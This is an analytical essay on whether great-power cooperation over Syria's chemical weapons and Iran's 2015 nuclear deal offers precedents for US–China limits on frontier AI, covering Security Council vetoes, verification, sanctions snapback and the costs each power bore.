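# Great-power concerts: disarming other states versus limiting their own members

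## Two kinds of great-power agreement, and the argument about AI

Great powers sometimes agree on rules about weapons even while they compete with one another. Some of these agreements restrict other countries, and some restrict the states that make them. In September 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, which the UN Security Council made binding in Resolution 2118. The resolution did not limit the arsenals of the states that drafted it. A treaty limiting frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, would be of the second kind, because it would mainly restrict companies in the United States and China. Each government would have to restrain its own laboratories and find a way to verify that its rival was doing the same.

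People often call both kinds of agreement great-power cooperation, and then treat a success with one as an argument for the other. In July 2015 the P5+1, made up of the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and Germany, was close to a deal restricting Iran's nuclear programme. World Politics Review's *Iran Nuclear Deal Could Cement P5+1 as New Great-Power Framework* (2015), published that month, already discussed using the format for other crises. Cronberg (2015) recounts in *P5+1 Diplomacy on Iran* that a debate began after the deal over whether the same format could settle the conflicts in Syria and Ukraine. Writers on AI draw on similar history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to the nuclear age for lessons about governing AI. How much Syria and Iran can add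 to those lessons depends on how much it matters that the powers were restricting another state rather than themselves.

### Outsiders and members

In a concert, rival great powers consult and act together to manage a problem without being allies. They may impose a limit on outsiders, which restricts states outside the concert (third states) or non-state groups such as terrorist organisations. They may also accept a limit on members, which restricts their own weapons or activities.

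This distinction resembles the older one between non-proliferation and arms control. Non-proliferation means preventing the spread of a weapon or capability to actors that do not have it. Arms control, in its narrower sense, means agreed limits on the weapons of the states that make the agreement. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, use the term more broadly to cover everything from research bans to rules on use in war, including non-proliferation treaties. The narrower sense is more useful for asking which states bear the burden of an agreement.

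The two kinds of agreement do not correspond neatly to different motives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims that states pursue in such talks: disarmament, stability and advantage. A state seeking advantage tries to keep weapons from countries it considers dangerous while preserving a balance that favours countries it trusts, as the victors of the First World War did when they imposed limits on Germany. But states also seek advantage in treaties that bind every signatory, by choosing limits that constrain their rivals more than themselves.

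An agreement's text can bind all parties equally and still look to one of them like a limit on outsiders. Under the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, an international body would have taken control of all dangerous nuclear activity, including America's, so on its face the plan limited its own members. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, rejected it. According to work by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz summarises, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance.

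Some AI proposals combine the two kinds of agreement. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict its parties' own development of superintelligence and commit them to help prevent it in states that don't join.

### The first concert did both

The word "concert" comes from the Concert of Europe, through which Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia, joined by France in 1818, managed the continent after the Napoleonic Wars. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) describes it as a set of often informal rules among the leading statesmen of the great powers. It had no permanent staff and almost no written procedure. Its central rule was that nobody would redraw Europe's borders without the great powers' collective consent, or at least without consulting them.

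Smaller states were subject to this rule but had no part in making it. In a secret clause of the First Treaty of Paris in 1814, the victors reserved the right to set the principles on which Europe's balance of power would rest. Their settlement did not restore Genoa, Venice or Poland as independent states. Even a limit on outsiders can split the powers when they disagree about which outsiders are dangerous. At Troppau in 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia went further than in 1814 and declared that they would bring a revolutionary state back into line, by force if necessary, when its revolution put others in immediate danger. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, rejected so general a right to intervene, although he did not object to a great power acting within its own sphere.

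The rule also restrained the states that wrote it. Russia repeatedly declined to exploit the weakness of the Ottoman Empire, and Britain endorsed a neutral Netherlands although, in Lascurettes's judgement, it could easily have made the country a satellite. McMillan (2007), in *The Conduct of Conduct*, finds the same pattern in the alliances of the period. States in the eighteenth century mostly allied against an enemy, but after 1815 they often allied to keep a dangerous partner close. McMillan writes that the target of the alliance "shifted from without to within". When war between Russia and the Ottomans threatened in the 1820s, the British statesman George Canning sought to join any Russian intervention so that Russia would not act alone.

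Historians dispute how much of this restraint the Concert caused. Realist scholars, who explain state behaviour by power and self-interest, doubt that it changed much. Lascurettes thinks the evidence is against them, because Europe's borders moved so little between 1815 and 1853, but McMillan concedes that the techniques of mutual restraint "failed all the time". The Concert's self-restraint also differs from anything that would be asked of AI developers. The powers passed up chances to take territory, and each could see whether an army had crossed a border. A limit on training AI systems would require developers to hold back a technology they are already building, in data centres whose work a rival cannot observe from outside.

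### What the Security Council can do, and to whom

President Franklin Roosevelt used the Concert as a guide in designing the group of great powers that became the Security Council, according to Lascurettes. Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter gives the Council a legal power over other states that the Concert never had. Under Article 39, the Council first decides that peace is threatened or broken, or that a state has committed aggression. Article 41 then lets it order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic ties. If it considers those inadequate, Article 42 allows military action, including blockade. Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions, so a resolution can bind a state that never agreed to it.

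A resolution of this sort needs nine votes from the fifteen members, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. The great powers insisted on the veto in 1945. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) quotes their joint statement that they could not be expected to take on a duty to act because of "a decision in which they had not concurred". The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in votes under Chapter VI, which concerns peaceful settlement, and under a related provision on regional bodies. A permanent member may therefore lawfully block action against itself in a Chapter VII vote on sanctions or force.

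For example, on 25 February 2022 the Security Council voted on a draft resolution about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), the sponsors had removed the Chapter VII language shortly before the vote and softened "condemns" to "deplores", apparently to win over China. Eleven members voted in favour, China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed the draft. Since the text now fell under Chapter VI, Russia arguably should have abstained as a party to the dispute, but members have very rarely observed that duty since 1960.

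A veto is hard to get around. The General Assembly can take up a blocked matter under a procedure called Uniting for Peace, but it can only make recommendations. All five states that hold the veto would have to ratify a Charter amendment to remove it. Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes up to the end of 2025, of which the Soviet Union and Russia cast 155, the United States 94 and China 21.

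None of this prevents the permanent members from agreeing to limits on themselves. Article 26 of the United Nations Charter tasks the Council with drawing up plans for regulating armaments, to be submitted to all UN members. The United States and China could likewise write an AI agreement into a Chapter VII resolution if both wished. The problem would arise if one of them later broke it and the other asked the Council to act. So far, the Council has mostly discussed AI rather than acted on it. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) describes repeated debates, several statements and an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026, while Security Council Report (2026) calls the Council's engagement sporadic and politically contested.

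### The argument in premises

The case against using Syria and Iran as precedents for AI runs as follows.

1. The agreements on Syria and Iran succeeded partly because the permanent members shared an interest in denying weapons to an outsider.
2. The permanent members gave up nothing themselves.
3. Limits on AI would cost the United States and China something they value.
4. Therefore the successes in Syria and Iran are weak evidence that the two countries could agree on AI limits or enforce them.

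The voting record gives some support to the claim about a shared interest. From 2011 onwards Russia vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria, by Security Council Report's count, yet it voted for Resolution 2118. A common wish to be rid of the chemical weapons is an obvious possible explanation. Cronberg's account of the Iran negotiations offers some evidence against the claim. In her account, the real bargaining took place between Washington and Tehran, with Oman mediating, and the Americans told the other powers little about it. Political will on those two sides came first. But she also holds that the presence of all five permanent members secured the Council's endorsement, because powers with a stake in a deal are less likely to spoil it later. Her account makes the shared interest a smaller part of the explanation without removing it, which is consistent with the word "partly" in the premise.

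Taken literally, premise 2 is too strong. The United States and its partners gave up leverage when they granted the sanctions relief that Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, needed. A critic could look for other sacrifices, such as lost trade, reduced influence over a client state or a forgone military strike. If these proved large, the Syria and Iran agreements would show that rival powers will make sacrifices for a joint result, but not that a power will restrict its own arsenal. To refute the narrower premise that the powers did not restrict themselves, the critic would have to find a clause in either agreement that limited a permanent member's own weapons or research.

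Premise 3 is about the future, which makes it harder to test. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from the view that AI can greatly amplify a state's power, and say this is why the United States, China and others are rapidly increasing their investment in it. Lamberth and Scharre give a historical reason to expect resistance. States have widely renounced chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are more useful to them. A limit on AI may also make states give up more than a few dangerous systems. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. If so, almost any ceiling on performance would give up some of that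 value.

However, a state gives up little by accepting a limit on something it fears. Suppose that leaders in both countries came to believe that a certain kind of AI system might escape their control. Each might then prefer to hold back unless it expected the other to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, where mistrust is a bigger obstacle to agreement than sacrifice. Hatz reports a related argument from Boudreaux that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common gain in limiting further spread. He thinks a similar basis for AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean. Evidence against premise 3 would include signs of such an idea in Washington and Beijing, or limits on narrow uses of AI that neither military much wants.

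The two cases are weak evidence that AI limits are possible, but they are not evidence that such limits are impossible. Great powers have at times limited weapons they prized, and those cases have to be judged separately. The conclusion is also weaker for an AI agreement that limits outsiders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would restrict non-participating states' access to the most advanced AI chips. Iran is a much closer parallel for that kind of proposal. Some lessons may also carry over regardless of who is restricted, such as how inspectors gain access to a site or how hostile governments keep talking during a crisis.

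### Four questions for each case

Whom did the agreement bind? The answer has to come from its effects as well as its text, as the Baruch Plan showed.

It matters what each power gave up, because a weapon in service, a planned weapon, money and a diplomatic bargaining chip are very different sacrifices. Lamberth and Scharre note that militaries may find it easier to accept a ban on something they do not yet rely on. If so, they will find a limit on AI harder to accept as they build the technology into their work.

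Verification means establishing that another party is keeping an agreement. Great powers can demand to inspect a third state's sites without opening their own. When they limit themselves, each must let a rival inspect it, and inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal weaknesses that the rival can exploit. This is the transparency–security trade-off, which Lamberth and Scharre take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman.

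The permanent members can use Chapter VII to punish a breach by a third state if they stay united, but against one another they have mainly the threat to respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre think this reciprocity is the main reason states comply, whatever the agreement's legal status. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. With AI, the threat would deter cheating only if the injured side could discover the breach in time to catch up.

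## Syria's chemical weapons: the 2013 agreement and Resolution 2118

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* puts the death toll at roughly 1,400. Syria was then in the third year of a civil war between President Bashar al-Assad's government and several opposition groups. The United States, Britain and France blamed the government for the attack, but Russia, which protected Assad on the Security Council, disputed this.

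President Barack Obama prepared to punish Syria with missile strikes, but he had trouble finding support. The British House of Commons voted on 29 August against taking part, and two days later Obama said he would ask Congress for approval first. On 9 September his secretary of state, John Kerry, said that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons but would not do it. Russia took up the idea within hours, and Syria accepted it the next day.

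Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, announced a detailed plan in Geneva on 14 September. On the same day Syria deposited its papers to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. The treaty's inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), reproduces the plan in its *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013). The plan gave Syria a week to list its chemical agents, munitions and facilities. By November, inspectors were to finish their first visits to the declared sites, and Syria's equipment for making chemicals and filling munitions was to be destroyed. Everything else was to be eliminated in the first half of 2014. Washington and Moscow had also reached a "shared assessment" of what Syria held, against which they could check the Syrian list.

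On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a decision based on this plan. Later that day the Security Council unanimously endorsed the decision in Resolution 2118, its first resolution on Syria in 17 months.

### What the Council ordered, and how it could punish a breach

According to the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013), the Council prohibited Syria from using, making, keeping or transferring chemical weapons. Syria had to give inspectors immediate and unfettered access to any chemical weapons site, and it could not choose the inspectors. The OPCW had to report on progress every month. The same prohibitions applied to the other parties in the war. All countries, especially Syria's neighbours, had to report attempts by non-state groups to acquire the weapons. The Council also declared for the first time that the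 use of chemical weapons anywhere was a threat to international peace.

The Council said it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria failed to comply. But it did not choose those measures in advance or say what would count as proof of a breach. To punish Syria, the Council would have to agree that Syria had broken the rules and pass a second resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

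The two foreign ministers described this arrangement differently. Kerry said that the United States had wanted a resolution "that would be enforced" and had got one, according to the United Nations' meeting record, *The situation in the Middle East* (2013). Lavrov told the same meeting that the resolution did not fall under Chapter VII and allowed no automatic coercion, and that any violation would have to be "100 per cent proved". He had similarly said in Geneva that the plan contained nothing about force or automatic sanctions (WBUR, 2013). Lavrov was right about the procedure. Both governments could vote in favour because the United States obtained a written promise of consequences, while Russia kept the power to decide whether they would follow.

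### Getting the chemicals out

States normally destroy their chemical weapons at home. Because Syria was at war, the United States and Russia preferred to ship as much as possible abroad. *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp 2015), a review the OPCW commissioned, describes the operation. The Syrian authorities moved the chemicals to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian cargo ships collected them. The most dangerous chemicals, mustard agent and a main ingredient of sarin, went on to the Italian port of Gioia Tauro. The OPCW (2014) reported that inspectors there watched crews transfer 600 tonnes to an American ship, the *Cape Ray*. In the Mediterranean, specialists on board neutralised the chemicals by hydrolysis, which uses water to break them down. Plants in Britain, Finland, Germany and the United States dealt with the other chemicals and the waste.

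Syria declared 1,328 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, according to Fox News. The OPCW (2014) gave a round figure of 1,300 tonnes for the amount that left the country. Syria also destroyed its isopropanol, an alcohol needed to make sarin, on its own territory.

The work fell behind schedule. Fighting interrupted the convoys in the spring of 2014, and for two months Syria said it could not reach the last storage site. When the final shipment sailed, Germany's foreign minister called the removal "nearly six months later than planned", in a statement quoted by the Arms Control Association. Destruction took longer still because some gas cylinders had deteriorated and become hazardous, according to the OPCW's *Destruction of declared Syrian chemical weapons completed* (2016).

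| Date | Progress | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2014 | The first load reaches Latakia | Trapp |
| 27 March 2014 | 49% of the chemicals due to go abroad have left Syria | Trapp |
| 25 April 2014 | 92% have left | Trapp |
| 23 June 2014 | The last 8%, about 100 tonnes, leaves | Arms Control Association |
| 24 July 2014 | All the exported chemicals have reached destruction facilities | OPCW |
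| 18 August 2014 | The team on the *Cape Ray* finishes its work | Trapp |
| 24 September 2014 | Destruction of the declared chemicals reaches 97.6% | Trapp |
| 4 January 2016 | The OPCW announces that destruction of the declared weapons is complete | OPCW |

Rival powers worked together on the operation. The United States supplied the *Cape Ray*, Britain sponsored destruction at two commercial plants, and Russia and China sent ships to help escort the cargo. American, Russian and Syrian experts met in The Hague and Moscow to settle how to demolish the hangars and tunnels that had housed production. By September 2015 an international fund for destroying the weapons had received just over €50 million. The money and effort the permanent members contributed were a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a weapon of their own would have been.

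### What the powers gained and gave up

The United States set aside a planned attack and, by Kerry's account, got more in return than the attack could have achieved. He told the Council that the original aim had been to "degrade and deter" Syria's chemical capability, whereas the resolution was meant to eliminate it. The United States may also have given up less than it seemed, since it is uncertain whether Obama would have ordered the strike after Britain had pulled out and without approval from Congress. A less visible drawback was that the plan made Assad a necessary partner for months while his forces kept fighting with conventional weapons. Ban Ki-moon, the UN secretary-general, told the Council that the resolution was "not a licence to kill" with conventional weapons.

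Russia let Syria, its ally, lose its chemical weapons, and let the Security Council place binding obligations on a government that Russia had shielded with three vetoes since 2011. Russia had reason to accept this, because it gave up less than Assad, who owned the arsenal. The agreement also headed off an American attack on him and let Moscow jointly write the terms of his disarmament, and Russia could veto any punishment.

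The other three permanent members gave up less. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that neither Syria nor the region could bear another war, so the agreement gave Beijing what it wanted in return for almost no concessions. France had first called for a resolution under Chapter VII but settled for a promise to use Chapter VII later. Britain, whose parliament had already ruled out military action, got a binding resolution.

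Between them, the permanent members gave up a military option, some protection for a client state and part of a negotiating position. But none of them accepted a new limit on its own weapons in 2013, and each could reasonably expect to gain more than it gave up.

A rival explanation mainly credits the threat of American strikes for the agreement. The Moscow Times (2014) reported that Syria agreed to surrender its arsenal when the United States threatened to attack, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) argued at the time that only verified disarmament could save Assad from such an attack. The timing supports this explanation, since Kerry noted that two weeks before the vote Syria would not even admit to having the weapons. The threat explains less well why Russia helped to write a binding resolution, or why Syria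 kept delivering chemicals through the spring of 2014, when an attack looked much less likely. Russian pressure and guarantees may have mattered there. Most likely, the threat was necessary to get Syria's consent and Russian cooperation turned that consent into a workable plan, but we cannot separate the two causes from a single case. If the threat was necessary, the precedent is even weaker for AI, since neither Washington nor Beijing could threaten to bomb the other without risking nuclear war.

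### A rule the enforcers had already accepted

All five permanent members joined the Chemical Weapons Convention long before Syria did. The treaty, in force since 1997, requires each member to declare its chemical weapons and destroy them under international inspection. In 2013 the powers therefore made Syria follow a rule they had already accepted themselves. This is the best evidence this case offers against the claim that the enforcers gave up nothing, because two of them were still destroying stockpiles far larger than Syria's. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the declared American stock at 31,000 tons and the Russian one at 41,000 metric tons, about thirty times what Syria declared.

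The United States and Russia, which had given Syria about nine months to destroy its chemical weapons, were also late in destroying their own. The treaty gave them ten years, and both asked for more time, citing environmental concerns and complications in the work. They then missed the extended deadline of April 2012. Russia finished on 27 September 2017, four years after the vote on Resolution 2118, and the United States on 7 July 2023.

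The size of the stockpiles accounts for some of this difference. But nobody threatened Russia and the United States, the two largest possessors, with Chapter VII measures for their delays, and either could have vetoed such measures. The treaty's other members let them continue under closer reporting. Both countries still went on destroying their weapons for years after the deadline, which suggests that a great power will comply with a limit on itself when it no longer much wants the weapon. Chemical weapons had limited military value for countries with nuclear arsenals and modern air forces.

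The powers first negotiated a general ban on chemical weapons that covered themselves, so twenty years later they could tell Syria to join it. Wang could present China's vote as part of its opposition to such weapons "in all forms". This order matters for AI because the United States and China have no comparable treaty that they could ask a third state to join. They could still agree to restrict others without restricting themselves, but they would lack a rule that already applied to everyone.

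### When enforcement would have cost Russia something

Chemical attacks resumed in Syria while ships were still loading its declared chemicals. Most of the early ones used chlorine, a common industrial chemical that Syria did not have to give up, although the Convention bans its use as a weapon. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, set up a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. The investigators concluded in 2016 that Syrian government forces had dropped chlorine on several towns and that the Islamic State group had used mustard agent.

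This was the situation for which the Council had promised Chapter VII measures. The United States, Britain and France proposed sanctions on people and organisations linked to the chemical programme, but Russia and China vetoed them on 28 February 2017. Five weeks later, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. In October, the joint investigators blamed the Syrian government. Russia rejected their methods and vetoed three draft resolutions to extend the investigation, one in October and two in November, and the investigation ended.

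Russia's interests had changed since 2013, when voting in favour had spared Assad an attack. By 2017 Russian aircraft had been fighting on his side for more than a year, and a vote in favour would have brought sanctions on his government or more findings against it. Russia said it objected to poor evidence, and the demand for "100 per cent" proof in 2013 allowed it to make that argument. But it blocked both the sanctions and the body collecting the evidence, which is hard to reconcile with wanting better proof.

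With the Council divided, its members acted outside it. Without Council authorisation, the United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase in April 2017, and a year later it struck three sites with Britain and France after an attack in the town of Douma. In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to let the OPCW identify attackers, since no state has a veto there. Governments have kept arguing about that role. Several raised it again at the treaty's annual conference in November 2025, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025).

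The OPCW's investigators found the Syrian air force responsible for 2017 attacks on the town of Al-Lataminah. The OPCW then gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons behind those attacks and correct its original declaration. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), a monitoring group, reports that Syria took none of the required steps. In April 2021 the treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, over Russian objections. The penalty was mild compared with the sanctions or force that Chapter VII allows.

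So a limit on a state outside the concert can lose its backing when that state is a member's client. The client then has much of the protection that the veto gives members.

### The weapons Syria kept

The agreement removed and destroyed the arsenal that Syria declared. During a civil war, Assad lost over a thousand tonnes of chemicals that he could have used or that armed groups could have captured, and no later chemical attack in Syria killed as many people as the one on Ghouta. But the agreement did not disarm him completely or stop him from using chemical weapons. The full size of the programme is still unknown, so nobody can say what share of it the declared stock represented.

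Inspectors suspected early on that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Syria amended it several times, adding a ricin production facility in July 2014, and from that year on the OPCW could not confirm that it was accurate. Inspectors could count what Syria showed them, but their right to visit "any and all sites" was of limited use for finding hidden stocks. They needed to know where to look, and a hostile government controlled the documents, the witnesses and much of the territory.

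After Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities began to help the inspectors. According to the United Nations, the OPCW had indications by March 2026 that more than 100 places beyond the 26 declared sites might have been involved in the programme. In May a team found what the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons* describes as a "significant amount" of undeclared weapons, materials and documents, including rockets of the type that hit Ghouta. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) traces the first disclosure of the find to the OPCW's monthly update of 26 May.

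In June Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a previously undeclared chemical for making nerve agents. The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. On 3 September the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that these were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had confirmed since 2014 (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The American delegate said that the bombs were empty. The OPCW had already restored Syria's suspended rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In November the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, spoke of "important progress" in her first speech to the treaty's annual conference (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Two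 days later the Syrian state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

Syria has also begun to pursue the people behind the attacks. The UK government (2026) welcomed the arrest of alleged perpetrators of the Ghouta attack, and Syria's ambassador said in September that the country was preparing its first trial over the use of chemical weapons. He complained that Israeli air attacks had at times halted inspections.

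The inspections went ahead because the government in Damascus wanted them, even though the great powers were divided. When the Council discussed the find in June, Russia's delegate said the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and told its supporters to "cool their ardour", while China's delegate wanted the matter closed quickly. By its own count, the Syrian government had by then arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

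## Iran's nuclear programme: the six-power talks and the 2015 deal

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, a nuclear weapon needs about 90%, and the same centrifuges can produce both. Other governments were therefore alarmed in 2002, when an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material. Iran has always said its programme is peaceful.

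Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, began negotiating with Iran in 2003. In February 2006 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, and Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Russia and China then joined the talks, and the group became known as the P5+1. Germany had no seat on the Council that year, but Cronberg writes that the United States wanted Germany to stay because it had useful contacts in Tehran.

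The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium in July 2006. Iran refused, and between December 2006 and June 2010 the Council imposed four rounds of sanctions.

### Why six governments with different aims agreed

Michael Singh explained the group's unity in the Washington Institute's *Why There Is Still a Role for the P5+1*, written as the talks entered their eighth year. The United States saw Iran as a broad threat because of its support for terrorism and activities in the Middle East. Many officials in Moscow and Beijing saw it as a possible, if difficult, partner in constraining American power. Iran also took care to stay out of Chechnya and Xinjiang, where Russia and China had trouble with Muslim separatists. Singh concluded that the six could work together only on the minimum they all agreed on, making Iran obey the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Washington and the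 Europeans had to pursue their complaints about human rights and Iran's regional conduct in other forums.

A less flattering explanation is that the nuclear powers were protecting their own position. An article in India Writes, published when the outline of a deal was already known, wrongly argued that an agreement would keep the P5+1 as the only states with nuclear weapons; Germany has none, while India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do. The article is more convincing on individual countries. Russia's claim to be a great power rested on its veto and its nuclear arsenal, and both would count for less if more states had nuclear weapons. China worried that an Iranian bomb might encourage Japan or Taiwan to build one.

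An episode in 2010 fits this second explanation. Brazil and Turkey, then elected members of the Council, persuaded Iran to send part of its enriched uranium to Turkey in exchange for reactor fuel. The United States dismissed the plan, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *A New Era of Global Diplomacy?* (2013), and three weeks later all five permanent members voted for the toughest sanctions yet, while Brazil and Turkey voted against them. But the permanent members also objected to the plan's terms, which would have let Iran keep enriching uranium and left it with more than an earlier version of the swap would have. Protecting their status could explain why all five opposed an Iranian bomb, but not why they argued for years over how much pressure to apply, since they had the same status to protect throughout.

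Their fear of a war probably mattered as well. The Carnegie article described the six as suspicious of one another on many strategic questions but united on Iran's programme, because a major war in the Middle East would be too damaging for any of them. Their unity had looked much less secure a few years before. Chubin (2009) wrote *The P5+1 and Iran's Nuclear Program* just after the discovery of a secret enrichment site near Qom. He thought the discovery had weakened those who gave Iran the benefit of the doubt, but he still asked whether the group could agree on sanctions. He also warned that if diplomacy failed, the countdown to military action would begin, an outcome no state preferred.

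In 2015 the powers shared a narrow interest in preventing an Iranian bomb, but for different reasons. Russia and China wanted neither an Iranian bomb nor a war to prevent one. The United States wanted to stop the bomb but also had other demands.

### What Iran accepted and what it received

Iran and the six powers (known as the P5+1, or E3/EU+3 in Europe) concluded the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Its preface records Iran's promise never to seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The detailed limits mattered more, because inspectors could measure whether Iran was complying with them.

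| Subject | Limit on Iran | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No higher than 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stockpile | At most 300 kg of low-enriched uranium | 15 years |
| Centrifuges | About 6,100 installed, down from about 19,000, with 5,060 enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Fordow, the underground site near Qom | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Arak, a heavy-water reactor | A new design that would yield much less plutonium, the other material used in bombs | Permanent redesign |
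| Inspection of undeclared sites | A procedure to settle disputes over access within 24 days | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | Continuous surveillance of the production of rotors and bellows | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | Tracking of all that Iran produced or bought | 25 years |

Samantha Power, the American ambassador, told the Security Council that the deal would remove two thirds of Iran's centrifuges and 98% of its enriched uranium. Iran had held enough uranium for ten weapons and would keep a fraction of what it needed for one, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). American officials estimated that Iran would now need about a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough material for a bomb. The limits were mainly meant to give the other parties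 time to find out and respond if Iran broke the rules.

In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the required cuts, and the Council ended its earlier sanctions. The European Union dropped its ban on Iranian oil. The United States stopped threatening to penalise foreign banks and companies that did business with Iran, and Iran regained access to tens of billions of dollars held abroad. Restrictions on trade in conventional arms and missile technology remained for some years. The United States also kept most of its ban on American trade with Iran, which Power justified by citing terrorism and human rights.

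Iran also got a deal that its politicians could defend at home. Cronberg quotes the former negotiator Saeed Jalili telling a parliamentary committee that Iran had negotiated with the P5+1 and never with the Americans. The larger group gave the Iranians political cover for talks that were mostly with Washington.

### What the powers gave up

The powers' policy towards Iran had been losing them trade and arms sales since well before 2015. The European Union bought about a fifth of Iran's oil exports until its embargo took effect in 2012. China, India, Japan and South Korea cut their purchases to avoid American penalties, and Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013. Russia cancelled a contract worth about $800 million to supply Iran with air-defence missiles.

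Some of these losses were less voluntary than others. The Council's resolutions never prohibited buying Iranian oil, and China bought less partly because an American law threatened to shut Chinese banks out of the US financial system. The case is therefore a weaker example of a great power making a sacrifice for a common aim, and a stronger example of one using economic pressure to change another's behaviour.

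Under the deal, the powers gave up the sanctions. This was close to a gain for Europe, because European companies wanted to return to the Iranian market and governments wanted an alternative to Russian gas. Russia had mixed interests. It could sell Iran reactors and weapons, but more Iranian oil on the market would lower the price of Russian oil when Western sanctions over Ukraine were already hurting Russia. India Writes noted this effect on oil prices before the deal was complete. Russia signed anyway, which is some evidence that it valued the outcome for more than its commercial benefits. The United States gave up its main means of pressing Iran on other issues, including missiles and armed groups in the region.

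These sacrifices were larger than those the powers made over Syria, but they were still limited to money and leverage. The deal did not reduce any permanent member's nuclear arsenal, restrict its enrichment or admit inspectors to its military sites.

### How snapback worked

Lifting sanctions worried the United States because restoring them would normally take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Resolution 2118 on Syria had left that problem unsolved. The negotiators solved it for Iran by having the Council vote on whether to keep sanctions lifted rather than whether to restore them. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* sets out this procedure, which became known as snapback.

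1. A party with a complaint would first take it to a joint commission of all the parties, and could then take it to their foreign ministers or an advisory board. This stage was meant to last about five weeks.
2. If the complaint remained unresolved, any participating state could notify the Security Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" of the deal.
3. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution that would *keep the sanctions lifted*. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
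4. A permanent member could veto that resolution.
5. If the Council did not adopt it, the old sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The United States, Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions alone, by notifying the Council and then vetoing the resolution, without persuading anyone else that Iran was guilty. The complaining state only had to believe that a serious breach had occurred, a far lower standard than Lavrov had set for Syria.

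Russia and China thus agreed in advance not to protect Iran with a veto, the most impressive thing either did in the two cases. They got some protection in return, since restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had signed lawfully in the meantime. The whole arrangement would also expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, unless someone had used snapback before then. Without the procedure, the United States would probably have insisted on keeping more sanctions in place, so Moscow and Beijing had reason to want it.

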